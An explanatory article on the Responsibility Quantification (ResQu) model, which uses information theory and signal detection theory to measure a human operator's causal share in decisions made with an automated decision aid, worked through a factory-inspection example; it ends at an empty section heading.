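# Measuring the human share of responsibility in human–automation systems with information theory

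## What is a person responsible for when a machine shares the decision?

The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) model measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much a person contributes to a decision shared with an automated system. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer of Tel Aviv University developed it for settings such as hospitals, control rooms and weapon systems, where a machine gathers evidence and may recommend an action, but a person makes the final decision. The model uses information theory, the study of uncertainty and how messages reduce it. Its first applications also use signal detection theory, which describes how well an observer can tell two kinds of case apart.

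For example, a factory inspector might have to decide whether parts are defective. She judges each part's length by eye and presses "Accept" or "Reject". Defective parts are longer on average than intact ones, but the lengths overlap, so a part of middling length could be either. An automated classifier (the decision aid, or simply the aid) turns a light above the part red if it classifies the part as defective and green if intact. The aid makes mistakes too, and she is free to go against it. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, had students do this job on a screen. Two in five parts were defective. Students earned one point for a correct decision, lost one for rejecting an intact part, and lost two for accepting a defective part.

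Suppose the light was green, the inspector pressed "Accept" on a defective part, and a customer complained. How much of the mistake was her doing?

### Senses of the word

The answer depends on what "responsible" means. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) take four senses of the word from philosophy and law. Role responsibility consists of the duties a person has and must answer for. The inspector has it from the day she takes the job, whether or not a bad part ever gets past her. Causal responsibility is how much her actions contributed to the outcome. Legal responsibility is liability to punishment or damages, and moral responsibility concerns whether she deserves blame or praise. The ResQu model measures only causal responsibility.

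A person can cause an outcome without being legally responsible for it. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, discuss a siege in London at which three police marksmen shot dead a barrister who was aiming a gun at the police. The marksmen caused his death, but an inquest ruled that they had fired lawfully. The inspector may be in roughly the reverse position. Her job description makes her answerable for every part, even if she contributes little to the decision because in practice she presses whichever button matches the light.

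The siege also shows why causal responsibility is hard to assign when several agents act together. Lawyers often apply a "but-for" test, under which a person caused a harm only if it would not have happened without their act. Each of the three wounds was enough to kill, so the man would still have died if any one shot had not been fired, and by this test no marksman caused his death. A similar difficulty arises when an inspector and an aid agree about a part, since either might have been enough to determine what happened to it.

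Douer and Meyer give a practical reason to care about causal responsibility. Psychologists treat causal contribution as a precondition for blame, and courts rely on it to determine liability, so a person with heavy duties and little causal influence is in a difficult position when something goes wrong. This mismatch can arise because the operator (the person who shares the decision with the automation) lacks the authority to do what the role demands. Following earlier work on human–machine systems, Douer and Meyer call this a responsibility–authority double bind. It can also arise because the operator has the authority but cannot see enough of the machine's workings to use it. Even an operator with full authority to override the machine may have little effect on the outcome because of the probabilities involved. A probabilistic measure is most useful for detecting this last kind of mismatch,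 which a job description would not reveal.

### Too little blame, or too much in one place

The philosophical worry behind this is usually called the "responsibility gap", after Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias starts from the principle that responsibility requires control. To have control, a person must know the relevant facts, be able to decide freely, and have real alternatives. For ordinary machines, the operating manual determines who has control. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, and an operator who runs it as specified accepts responsibility for the consequences. For example, someone who burns down his house with a normally functioning candle is at fault, but the manufacturer is at fault if the candle explodes.

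Machines that learn upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that stores pictures of the terrain it crosses, with an estimate of how difficult each stretch was, and steers by that record. The vehicle falls into a hole, though no command from the operator on Earth sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle chose its route using data it collected after landing. Matthias argues that such cases create a responsibility gap, because "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to assume responsibility for them.

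Matthias argues that having a person check every decision cannot always close the responsibility gap. For a system that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images, such checking would defeat the purpose, which is to serve places with no senior pathologist. More generally, he thinks supervision is impossible when the machine has better information than its supervisor or works too fast to follow. The first condition can hold even for a machine that doesn't learn, such as a fixed classifier with a good sensor that gives it better information than the factory inspector has.

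Matthias's "responsibility gap" concerns whom it would be just to hold responsible. Douer and Meyer use the term for the inability to divide causal responsibility between people and machines. A good measure could close this second gap without closing the first, because knowing how much the inspector contributed does not settle who ought to pay the customer.

Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher at the Data & Society Research Institute, describes the opposite failure, in which people blame the wrong person or blame the right person far too much. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator of a complex system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest person, who had only limited control over what the technology did.

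Elish's main cases are accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators relied on other readings, inferred that there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers reported "human error". In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and coverage soon focused on the safety driver, who had been looking down. Investigators later found that the software had misclassified the pedestrian and that automatic braking, which might have stopped the car, was disabled. Elish does not think the human operator always gets the blame when an automated system fails. When the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, plaintiffs and the press blamed the manufacturer and its software. She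 thinks this was partly because the public heard of the accidents only after months of inquiry.

Elish grants that the actions of the Three Mile Island crew led to the accident and made it worse, so these stories don't prove that the operators did nothing of consequence. The crew lacked accurate information and a control room designed to supply it. The inspector who goes along with the light in nearly every case and then takes the blame for its errors is a clearer example of someone who barely influenced the system. A measure of causal contribution can identify cases like hers.

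### Dividing up the task

We can't say how much a person contributes without knowing which parts of the work the machine does. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguish four functions that a machine can take over, which are acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. Each function can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and the level may differ between functions in the same system. The inspector's aid takes its own measurement, analyses it and shows her the result, and she chooses the action. If a mechanical arm sweeps rejected parts off the belt when she presses the button, the factory has also automated carrying out the action, but she still chooses it.

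Debates about control tend to use cruder terms, which come largely from the argument over autonomous weapons. *Losing Humanity* (Human Rights Watch, 2012) gives typical definitions. With a human *in* the loop, a weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. With a human *on* the loop, it acts by itself, but an operator oversees it and can override it. With a human *out of* the loop, it acts without any human input. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) still makes much the same distinctions. In the factory, an inspector in the loop must press a button before any part leaves the belt, while an inspector on the loop watches the arm remove red-lit parts and can stop it.

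Douer and Meyer regard this difference as smaller than people commonly think. In both arrangements the operator has to decide, on the same evidence, whether to act or to abort. The only difference is whether she carries out her decision by pressing a button or by doing nothing. If time pressure is ignored, their model gives the same result for both. People may well find it easier to let a machine proceed than to tell it to, in which case the arrangements would differ in practice. Human Rights Watch had already noted that the labels can mislead. It counts a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous when the supervision is very limited, and it cites an army lawyer's remark that oversight is ineffective if the operator is merely a rubber stamp.

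### Uncertainty in bits

An operator who rubber-stamps a machine's recommendations is predictable to anyone who knows what the machine recommended. Information theory provides a way to measure that predictability.

Its basic quantity is entropy, the average uncertainty about the value of a variable. For a variable X that takes each value x with probability p(x),

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

Entropy is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, heads carries 0.15 bits of surprise (−log₂ 0.9) and tails carries 3.32 bits (−log₂ 0.1). The coin's entropy is the average of these, weighted by how often each side comes up, which is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero because the outcome is certain.

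Given two variables, we can ask how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose an inspector has handled 100 parts as follows.

| | Reject | Accept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Green light | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

Let X be her action and Y the colour of the light. Someone who cannot see the light knows only that she rejects 45 parts in 100, so her action is nearly as uncertain as a fair coin toss, with H(X) = 0.993 bits. Someone who sees red knows that she rejects four parts in five, which leaves 0.722 bits of uncertainty. After green she rejects one part in ten, which leaves 0.469 bits, the same as the lopsided coin. Each colour comes up half the time, so the average remaining uncertainty, called the conditional entropy H(X|Y), is 0.595 bits. Subtracting the entropy of the light from the joint entropy H(X,Y), which is the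 entropy of the four inner cells taken together, gives the same result, 1.595 − 1 = 0.595 bits.

Knowing the light reduces uncertainty about the inspector's action from 0.993 to 0.595 bits. This reduction, about 0.40 bits, is the mutual information I(X;Y). Knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the light by the same amount. Entropy doesn't measure stakes, so a needless rejection and a shipped defect may count equally in the entropy of her actions, though one costs the factory twice as much as the other. The ResQu measure is built on the 0.595 bits of uncertainty about her action that remain once the light is known.

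### Two overlapping curves

The table records what an inspector did. Douer and Meyer use signal detection theory to work out what she *should* do, given her eyesight and the quality of the aid.

The theory represents ambiguous evidence as two bell curves of equal width on a scale of length, one for intact parts ("noise") and one, further to the right, for defective parts ("signals"). The distance between their peaks, in standard deviations, is the detection sensitivity, d′. At d′ = 0 the curves coincide and a detector can only guess. The laboratory task used two levels of sensitivity for both people and aids. The less accurate detectors had d′ = 1, where the curves overlap heavily, and the accurate ones had d′ = 2.3.

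The cutoff between accepting and rejecting a part depends on the response criterion, β, as well as on sensitivity, d′. The criterion is the height of the signal curve divided by the height of the noise curve at the cutoff. A detector with β = 2 calls a part defective only if its length is at least twice as likely for a defective part as for an intact one. If the zero of the scale lies midway between the peaks, the cutoff is at ln β / d′, so β = 1 puts it where the curves cross.

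Every decision then has one of four outcomes, with the payoffs from the experiment in brackets:

| | Reject | Accept |
|---|---|---|
| Defective part | True positive (+1) | False negative (−2) |
| Intact part | False positive (−1) | True negative (+1) |

With β = 1, the less accurate aid correctly shows red for 69 percent of defective parts and wrongly shows red for 31 percent of intact ones. For the more accurate aid, the figures are 87 and 13 percent.

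The best criterion follows from the payoffs and the base rate, meaning the proportion P of parts that are defective. If a part is defective, rejecting it leaves the factory three points better off than accepting it (+1 instead of −2). If it is intact, rejecting it leaves the factory two points worse off. Rejection therefore pays whenever three times the probability that the part is defective exceeds twice the probability that it is intact. Separating out the base rate and writing V for the value of each outcome gives

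β\* = [(1 − P) / P] × [(V(true negative) − V(false positive)) / (V(true positive) − V(false negative))].

For the inspector working alone, this is (0.6 / 0.4) × (2 / 3) = 1. Intact parts are more common, which is a reason to demand stronger evidence before rejecting one, but missing a defect loses more points than rejecting an intact part, and the two effects cancel. If a missed defect lost one point instead of two, the best criterion would be 1.5 and she should let more doubtful parts through.

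An aid changes the base rate. With the less accurate aid, 60 percent of parts are defective after a red light and 23 percent after a green one. Putting those proportions into the formula gives the inspector two criteria instead of one, about 0.45 under red and 2.2 under green. With the accurate aid, the proportions are 82 and 9 percent, and the criteria move further apart, to about 0.14 and 7. She should then overrule a green light only when the length she sees is at least seven times as likely for a defective part as for an intact one. She is free to disagree with the light, but if her own d′ is 1 and her errors are independent of the aid's, she will have good reason to do so for only about one green-lit part in 75.

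### From Conant to the ResQu model

Signal detection theory treats the inspector and the aid as two detectors. To treat them as parts of a single system, Douer and Meyer drew on the work of the systems theorist Roger Conant. Information theory began with messages passing from one point to another. In 1976 Conant applied a version that handles many variables at once to systems of interacting parts. In his scheme, every variable sends messages about its own value, and other variables receive them to varying degrees. This turns an account of causes and effects into a network of transmitters, channels and receivers, which can include people as well as circuits. We can measure each flow of information in bits.

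Douer and Meyer combined this network with the four functions that Parasuraman and colleagues had distinguished. They posted their model in 2018 and published it in an engineering journal in 2020, with an autonomous weapon as the worked example. In the model, the person and the automation each acquire information from a common environment, analyse it and select an action, and they may pass results to each other. A final variable represents the action that the whole system carries out. Douer and Meyer define the person's contribution as the uncertainty about this action that remains for an observer who knows everything the automation measured, computed and recommended.

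## How does the model turn the human contribution into a number?

Douer and Meyer give the automation a variable Y and the person a variable X for each of the first three functions that Parasuraman and colleagues distinguished. The fourth function has one shared variable, Z, for the final action.

| Function | Automation | Person | In the factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Y₁ … Yₘ | X₁ … Xₘ | Each one's measurement of the part |
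| Analysing it | Yₐ | Xₐ | The probability each assigns to "defective" |
| Choosing an action | Yₛ | Xₛ | The colour of the light; the inspector's choice |
| Carrying it out | Z | Z | The part leaves the belt or stays on it |

The environment can be in any of N states (two in the factory, defective and intact), and each state has m measurable properties. Some properties may be observable only to the person or only to the automation. The aid's algorithm uses its measurements to set the colour of the light. The inspector sees the light before she decides, so Yₛ is an input to Xₐ. Her choice depends on her analysis and on how much she minds each kind of mistake.

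The design of the system determines how the two choices combine into Z. In the inspection task, Z is the inspector's choice. In a car with automatic emergency braking, the automation sometimes overrides the driver, and Z then follows Yₛ.

### The ratio

Douer and Meyer define the human share as

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁, …, Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z).

The model divides the remaining uncertainty by H(Z), the uncertainty about the action for someone who knows nothing about the particular case. The result is the fraction of H(Z) that the automation's records cannot remove.

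Douer and Meyer attribute this remainder to the person because they assume that nothing inside the system adds noise or blocks information. Z then depends only on the two choices and the rule for combining them, so once the automation's choice is known, any remaining uncertainty about Z comes from the person. A "Reject" button that failed at random one time in twenty would violate the assumption. Its failures would make the action harder to predict from the aid's records, and the calculation would wrongly add this uncertainty to the inspector's share. The remainder also includes everything that varies on her side, from spotting a defect the aid missed to guessing carelessly, so whether the share measures causal influence is a separate question.

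The share is 1 when the action is statistically independent of everything the automation did. It is 0 when the automation's variables completely determine the action, so the same action would have followed without the person.

A person can press every button and still have a share of 0. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) describes a dairy in Israel where a sensor alerts the control room when a milk tank is empty. The operator then presses a button that flushes the tank with detergent. Occasionally a sensor short-circuits and reports that a full tank is empty, and flushing that tank ruins the milk.

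The researchers calculated from the factory's records that each tank produces 4.8 true alerts a day and about 0.0012 false ones, so 99.975 percent of alerts are true. The operators, who refill the tanks themselves, estimated that they could tell a full tank from an empty one nine times in ten. But even when an operator believes the tank is full, the probability that it is empty after an alert is 0.998. Flushing a full tank costs 5,040 shekels on average, while climbing up to inspect an empty one costs 750 in lost production. The expected cost after such an alert is therefore about 11 shekels for flushing and 748 for inspecting. A rational operator flushes after every alert and never otherwise. Anyone who knows what the sensor reported can predict the action with certainty, so the numerator is zero.

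### An operator with a decision aid

The formula becomes much simpler for an operator who sees an aid's classification and then has the final say. Let Y be the aid's output and X the operator's choice. Since Z is the same as X, Douer and Meyer reduce the human share to

Resp(Z) = H(X|Y) / H(X) = [H(X,Y) − H(Y)] / H(X).

Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, derived the rule behind the second step, H(X,Y) = H(Y) + H(X|Y).

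The inspector in the earlier example rejected 40 of the 50 parts with a red light and 5 of the 50 with a green light. The entropies already calculated for her give a share of (1.595 − 1) / 0.993, or 0.60.

She went against the light for only 15 of the 100 parts, so the result does not mean that she decided 60 of them. Entropy rises steeply when a predictable choice has a few exceptions. If she had accepted every part with a green light, a green light would have left no uncertainty about her choice. Rejecting one such part in ten leaves 0.469 bits, almost half the uncertainty of a coin toss.

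The share also doesn't depend on whether her decisions were good. The data on the 100 decisions don't include which parts were actually defective. Her share would be 0.60 whether her 15 departures from the light all corrected the aid's mistakes or were all mistakes of her own. Douer and Meyer often write of the human contribution to "outcomes", but Z is the action taken, not the harm or benefit that follows. In the factory, Z is whether the part stays on the belt or comes off, and doesn't include any later customer complaints.

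Douer and Meyer misprint the formula in their laboratory paper, with H(X) in place of H(Y) in the numerator, and the same mistake appears in the dairy paper. The misprinted numerator measures the uncertainty about the light that remains once the inspector's choice is known. In the example, the mistake changes the result only from 0.60 to 0.61, because the light and her choices both split almost evenly. The error is much larger for an inspector who ignores the aid and rejects half of all parts at random while the light is red for one part in ten. Her share should be 1, but the misprinted formula gives 0.47.

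The short formula also leaves out the aid's measurements, which the general definition includes along with its light. Those measurements can help predict what the inspector will do even if she never sees them. Suppose the aid recorded a strong reading for 25 of the parts with a red light and a weak reading for the other 25, and she rejected 23 of the first group and 17 of the second. Her choices follow the hidden readings because a part that is clearly too long is easier for both her and the aid to detect. Knowing the readings reduces the uncertainty about her choices from 0.595 to 0.561 bits, which lowers her share from 0.60 to 0.57. The short formula and the general definition give the same share only when the hidden readings add no information about her choice beyond what the light provides. Otherwise, the short formula gives a higher share.

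This follows from measuring only the person's *unique* contribution. Whatever she noticed that the automation's records also reveal counts toward the automation.

### In the loop and on the loop

The formula can also measure the effect of changing the inspector's authority. Suppose a mechanical arm removes every part with a red light, so the inspector can no longer save any of them. She still decides on the 50 parts with a green light and rejects 5 of them, as before. Someone who knows the light is now uncertain only about which green-light parts will be rejected, and the inspector's share falls to 0.24.

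Now suppose the arm removes parts with a red light unless she stops it. She has moved from in the loop to on the loop but kept her authority. If she makes the same decisions as before, the arm removes 40 of the 50 parts with a red light and she saves the other 10. Entropy depends only on how often each combination of light and action occurs, so her share is still 0.60. Douer and Meyer therefore get the same score for an autonomous weapon under both arrangements. In their example, the operator can also order an attack on something the weapon classified as harmless, so the operator has the same options in both.

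The equality may not hold if an inspector on the loop reacts slowly, because she has to stop the arm before it reaches the part. If she is too slow for half of the 10 parts she wants to save, the arm removes 45 parts instead of 40, and her share falls to 0.47 even though her judgement has not changed.

| Arrangement | Red-light parts removed (of 50) | Green-light parts removed (of 50) | Uncertainty left once the light is known (bits) | Human share |
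|---|---|---|---|---|
| She decides about every part | 40 | 5 | 0.595 | 0.60 |
| The arm acts unless she stops it, and she is always in time | 40 | 5 | 0.595 | 0.60 |
| The arm acts unless she stops it, and she is too slow half the time | 45 | 5 | 0.469 | 0.47 |
| The arm removes every part with a red light | 50 | 5 | 0.234 | 0.24 |

### An older statistic, turned round

Statisticians already had a measure of how well one variable predicts another in terms of entropy. Theil's uncertainty coefficient, which bears the name of the econometrician Henri Theil, is the fraction of the uncertainty about X that disappears once Y is known:

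U(X|Y) = I(X;Y) / H(X) = [H(X) − H(X|Y)] / H(X).

For the inspector, the light removes 0.397 of the 0.993 bits of uncertainty about her choices, so Theil's coefficient is 0.40 and her share is the remaining 0.60. When there is a single aid and the operator makes the final decision, the human share is always one minus this coefficient.

Douer and Meyer acknowledge the relation to Theil's coefficient and point to two differences. Their measure is the uncertainty that remains instead of the uncertainty removed, which is only a subtraction. It also covers a whole system of interdependent variables instead of a single pair. This difference is more substantial, because the information-flow model determines which variables belong to the automation and how the final action comes about. In the simple case, though, only the interpretation is new. Theil's coefficient describes an association, and Douer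 and Meyer interpret its complement as a share of responsibility.

The human share also has the coefficient's properties. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it works for categories with no natural order and for nonlinear relationships. It does not depend on the direction of the relationship. An inspector who always did the opposite of what the light recommended would be as predictable as one who always followed it, so her share would also be 0. If an inspector accepted every part whatever the light showed, H(X) would be zero and her share would be undefined.

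### Steady behaviour

An entropy calculated from past decisions is informative only if the probabilities behind them stay constant. Douer and Meyer therefore assume that the person and the automation together form a system that is stationary, meaning its probabilities don't change over time, and ergodic. Shannon explains that every long sequence from an ergodic source shows the same frequencies, so averages along one sequence match averages over all the sequences the source could have produced.

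An inspector who is still learning violates stationarity. Suppose she obeys the light for her first 50 parts, stops trusting it, and then tosses a coin for each of the next 50. If the light is red half the time in both periods, her share is 0 in the first and 1 in the second. But over all 100 parts she rejects about three-quarters of the red-light parts and a quarter of the green-light ones, which gives a share of 0.81. This matches neither period, nor their average of 0.5.

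Ergodicity fails if the factory employs one inspector who always obeys and another who always tosses a coin. Each behaves steadily, but no record of the first, however long, would show how the second works. Pooling their decisions gives the same misleading 0.81. Calculating a separate share for each inspector avoids this problem.

To deal with changes over time, Douer and Meyer suggest repeating the calculation at intervals to see whether the share stabilises. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), they add that the calculation can often be limited to periods when behaviour was stable. They had done this in the laboratory, where participants practised on 50 parts with each aid and the researchers calculated responsibility from the next 50. They judged the first block long enough for participants to finish learning and the second short enough to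 prevent fatigue.

### The data it needs

For an existing system with a simple aid, a practitioner needs only a log of what the aid showed and what the operator then did, without knowing which parts were really defective. Standard software, such as DescTools' *Uncertainty Coefficient* function for the statistical language R, can compute Theil's coefficient from a table of counts and supply a confidence interval. The human share is one minus this coefficient.

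An estimate from a small sample can differ a lot from the long-run share by chance, so it needs a confidence interval. For the inspector's 100 decisions, the usual large-sample approximation gives an interval of about 0.42 to 0.77. Halving its width would take about 400 decisions in total.

Small samples also bias the calculated conditional entropy downward. In *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, Bâ (2026) derives an average error of about r(s − 1)/2n nats for n observations, where the known variable has r possible values and the other has s. One nat is about 1.44 bits. For the inspector, r and s are both 2, so the error is only 0.014 bits, and correcting both entropies for bias raises her share from 0.60 to 0.61.

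The error grows quickly as a practitioner includes more of the automation's variables, which the general definition requires. If the aid's measurements and recommendations formed 40 combinations, the error with 100 decisions would be about 0.29 bits, and the person would seem to contribute much less than she did. Reducing the error below 0.01 bits would take about 2,900 decisions, compared with about 145 for a simple red or green light.

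A designer can also calculate a share before anyone has used the system. In Douer and Meyer's signal-detection version, the calculation needs the base rate, the detection sensitivities of the person and the aid, and the relative payoffs of right and wrong decisions. From these the designer fills in the table that an operator's log would otherwise supply. Take an inspector and an aid who both have d′ = 1, with the payoffs from the experiment. The aid shows red for 69.1 percent of defective parts and 30.9 percent of intact ones. After a red light, a rational inspector rejects 90.4 percent of the defective parts and 62.1 percent of the intact ones. The probability that a part gets a red light and she rejects it is

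(0.4 × 0.691 × 0.904) + (0.6 × 0.309 × 0.621) ≈ 0.365.

Calculating the other three cells in the same way gives a share of 0.69. This is her *theoretical responsibility*, which assumes that she is rational, that she knows how good the aid is, and that, given the true state of the part, her errors are independent of the aid's. The general definition makes none of these assumptions and also applies to the *measured responsibility* of people who behave less rationally.

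Designers will rarely know all these inputs exactly. Douer and Meyer recommend varying them to see how much the human share changes. They argue that a rough idea of how the person's abilities compare with the aid's is often enough to narrow down the share.

### What the number is for

Douer and Meyer present the share as the average contribution that a person with certain abilities can be expected to make over many future cases under a particular design. The same formula, applied to a log, gives the average over many past cases. It cannot give the inspector's share in the one defective part that led to a complaint, because a single case provides only one value for each variable, not the distribution needed to calculate entropy.

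Douer and Meyer intend the measure mainly for comparing designs and policies before anyone adopts them. A factory choosing between the light and an arm that removes every part with a red light could see that the arm would cut the inspector's share from 0.60 to 0.24, and then consider whether it still makes sense to hold her answerable for every part. They also propose the share as an estimate of how meaningful a person's involvement is, because they assume that meaningful control requires at least some causal responsibility. They don't treat a high share as a goal, and it would be a poor one, since the factory could raise a rational inspector's share simply by giving her a less accurate light.

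## What happens to the human share as the automation improves?

As the aid improves, a rational operator has reason to overrule it less often, and her share of responsibility shrinks. How quickly it shrinks depends on how well she can judge the case on her own and on whether she and the aid's designers give the same weight to each type of error. Douer and Meyer analyzed this first for a hypothetical weapon system and later for the inspection task.

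### The weapon system

The weapon scans an area and detects every object in it. Some objects are targets, and others only resemble targets. An automated module classifies each object, and the operator sees the classification and decides whether to engage. She can overrule the module in either direction. To calculate her share before anyone has used the weapon, Douer and Meyer make five assumptions:

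- The operator's evidence and the module's evidence each follow two bell curves of equal width, one for targets and one for everything else.
- The operator and the system's designers attach the same values to the four possible outcomes.
- The operator's values do not depend on what the module recommended.
- Once we know what an object really is, the operator's evidence and the module's evidence are uncorrelated.
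- The operator is rational and knows the module's sensitivity and criterion.

The third assumption would be violated if the operator expected more blame for a mistake made against the module's advice than for one made following it. The fourth is plausible if, for example, the operator uses an object's appearance and the module uses its electromagnetic signature. The fifth requires the operator to know how often the module makes each kind of mistake, but not whether it is mistaken about the object in front of her.

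In the numerical example, one object in five is a target. The payoffs lead both the module and an unaided operator to use a criterion of β = 2.7. Douer and Meyer vary the two sensitivities between 0.6, barely better than guessing, and 3, where the curves hardly overlap.

The operator's share of responsibility falls below 0.20 when the module's sensitivity is more than double hers, and is very close to 0 when it is more than triple hers, even though she always makes the final decision. If her sensitivity is more than triple the module's, she is almost fully responsible.

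When the operator and the module are equally sensitive, the human share depends on how sensitive they are. It lies between 0.60 and 0.80 if both are poor and between 0.40 and 0.60 if both are good. A poor module adds little to the operator's own evidence, so she relies on that evidence even though it is weak. If both are good, the module's output deserves about as much weight as her own evidence.

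### One inspector, step by step

The inspection task shows where such numbers come from. The base rate is still 40 percent, and the payoffs are the same as before. Suppose the inspector has d′ = 1 and works with the accurate aid, which has d′ = 2.3 and uses β = 1.

The aid's two curves peak at −1.15 and +1.15, and its cutoff is at 0. It therefore shows red for 87.5 percent of defective parts and 12.5 percent of intact ones. The proportion of all parts that get a red light is

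(0.4 × 0.875) + (0.6 × 0.125) = 0.425.

After a red light, the probability of a defect is 0.35 / 0.425, or about 0.82. After a green light it is 0.05 / 0.575, or about 0.09.

Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give a short way to find the inspector's criteria for red and green. After an alarm, she multiplies the criterion she would use alone by the aid's false-positive rate divided by its true-positive rate. After silence, she multiplies it by the aid's true-negative rate divided by its false-negative rate. Her criterion alone is 1, so

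β(red) = 0.125 / 0.875 ≈ 0.143 and β(green) = 0.875 / 0.125 ≈ 7.0.

Each cutoff is ln β / d′, and her d′ is 1, so the two cutoffs are about −1.95 and +1.95. Her curves peak at −0.5 and +0.5, so both cutoffs lie far out in the tails. After a red light she accepts a part only if it looks very short, and after a green light she rejects one only if it looks very long.

| | Defective parts she rejects | Intact parts she rejects | All parts she rejects |
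|---|---|---|---|
| After red | 99.3% | 92.6% | 98.1% |
| After green | 7.4% | 0.7% | 1.3% |

The last column is the average of the other two, weighted by how common defective parts are under each colour. For red, it is (0.82 × 99.3) + (0.18 × 92.6).

Someone who sees a red light is left with 0.136 bits of uncertainty about what she will do. After a green light, 0.100 bits remain. Weighted by how often each colour comes up, the conditional entropy H(X|Y) is

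(0.425 × 0.136) + (0.575 × 0.100) ≈ 0.116 bits.

She rejects 42.4 percent of all parts, so H(X) is 0.983 bits, and her share is 0.116 / 0.983, or about 0.12.

Here, her low share of responsibility matches her small contribution to the factory's results. She goes against the light on about 1.6 of every 100 parts. If she always followed it, she would expect to earn 70.0 points per 100 parts. Making the best use of her own eyes raises this to 70.7. Without the light, she would earn 26.0.

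Meyer and Kuchar found the same pattern when they calculated the best sensitivity (d′) that a person and a binary aid can reach together. A person with d′ = 1 and an aid with d′ = 2 can reach only about 2.06. They could reach √(1² + 2²), or about 2.24, if the aid passed on its full measurement, but a binary aid shows only one of two signals, so some of that information is lost. A person and an aid gain most from each other when they are about equally sensitive. If each has d′ = 1, they can reach about 1.3 together.

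### Other inspectors and other aids

In their laboratory paper, Douer and Meyer calculated the share for all four pairings of a less accurate or accurate inspector with a less accurate or accurate aid. They added a fifth case in which the aid uses a very different criterion. The cutoffs and rejection rates below come from the same steps as the worked example.

| Inspector's d′ | Aid's d′ | Aid's β | Cutoff after red | Cutoff after green | Red-light parts she rejects | Green-light parts she rejects | Human share |
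|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.81 | +0.81 | 79% | 16% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 1 | −1.95 | +1.95 | 98% | 1% | 0.12 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 1 | −0.35 | +0.35 | 64% | 23% | 0.87 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 1 | −0.85 | +0.85 | 87% | 7% | 0.47 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 0.03 | −0.43 | +4.55 | 65% | almost none | 0.73 |

Replacing the less accurate aid with the accurate one cuts the share from 0.69 to 0.12 for the less accurate inspector and from 0.87 to 0.47 for the accurate inspector. The accurate inspector also moves her cutoffs less in response to the same aid. Meyer and Kuchar point out that the best ratio between the criteria for the green and red lights depends only on the quality of the aid. Both inspectors should therefore demand about 49 times as much evidence to reject a part under the accurate aid's green light as under its red light. The accurate inspector's evidence changes more steeply with length,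 so her two cutoffs can be closer together.

The table also shows that the share depends on more than the ratio between the two sensitivities. The inspector and the aid are equally good in the first and fourth rows, but her share is 0.69 in one and 0.47 in the other. If both had d′ = 3, it would be 0.32. The figure of 0.20 for an aid with double the person's sensitivity does not carry over exactly from the weapon to the factory. With the factory's base rate and payoffs, the share is 0.27 if the inspector has d′ = 0.6 and the aid 1.2, 0.21 if they have 1 and 2, and 0.12 if they have 1.5 and 3. A designer can use 0.20 as a rough guide for such an aid, but has to calculate the share for the particular system.

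### When the aid guards against a different mistake

The inspector's share is six times as large in the last row of the table as in the second, even though the aid is equally sensitive and she is no better at the task.

The aid's criterion accounts for the difference. With β = 0.03, the aid shows red whenever a part's length is at least 0.03 times as likely for a defective part as for an intact one. Designers might choose this criterion if they badly wanted to avoid shipping defects. The aid now catches 99.6 percent of defective parts, but it also shows red for 65 percent of intact ones. Nearly four parts in five get a red light, and only 51 percent of those are defective.

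When the light is green, the part is now intact with a probability of 99 percent, and the inspector almost always accepts it. She would reject it only if she saw a length at least 4.55 standard deviations above the midpoint. After a red light, she decides mostly by eye, much as she would without an aid. She sets her cutoff at −0.43 and rejects about 65 percent of the red-light parts. Almost all the uncertainty about her actions therefore comes from red-light parts. It amounts to 0.786 × 0.933, or about 0.73 bits. Since she rejects about half of all parts, H(X) is almost exactly 1 bit.

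Douer and Meyer attribute the result to incentives. If the designers weigh mistakes differently from the operator, she has reason to rely less on their aid, even if it can tell the two kinds of case apart much better than she can. Similarly, in the weapon system, when the module is three times as sensitive as the operator, her share is below 0.10 if their criteria are similar and between 0.40 and 0.50 if the criteria differ by more than a factor of ten. If she is three times as sensitive as the module, her share is very high whatever criterion the module uses.

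The effect also depends on how little the light can convey. An aid's d′ describes the evidence it has, but the inspector sees only a colour. With β = 1, the colour carries 0.44 bits of information about whether the part is defective, and with β = 0.03 only 0.17. If the aid displayed its estimate of the probability of a defect, the inspector could apply her own criterion to the aid's evidence, and the designers' preferences would make no difference to her.

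Although the inspector's share is higher, the best score she can expect falls from 70.7 points per 100 parts to 41.9. She contributes more of the decision because the badly tuned light leaves more of the work to her weaker eyes. A high human share in an existing system could therefore mean that the aid needs adjusting.

### The two propositions

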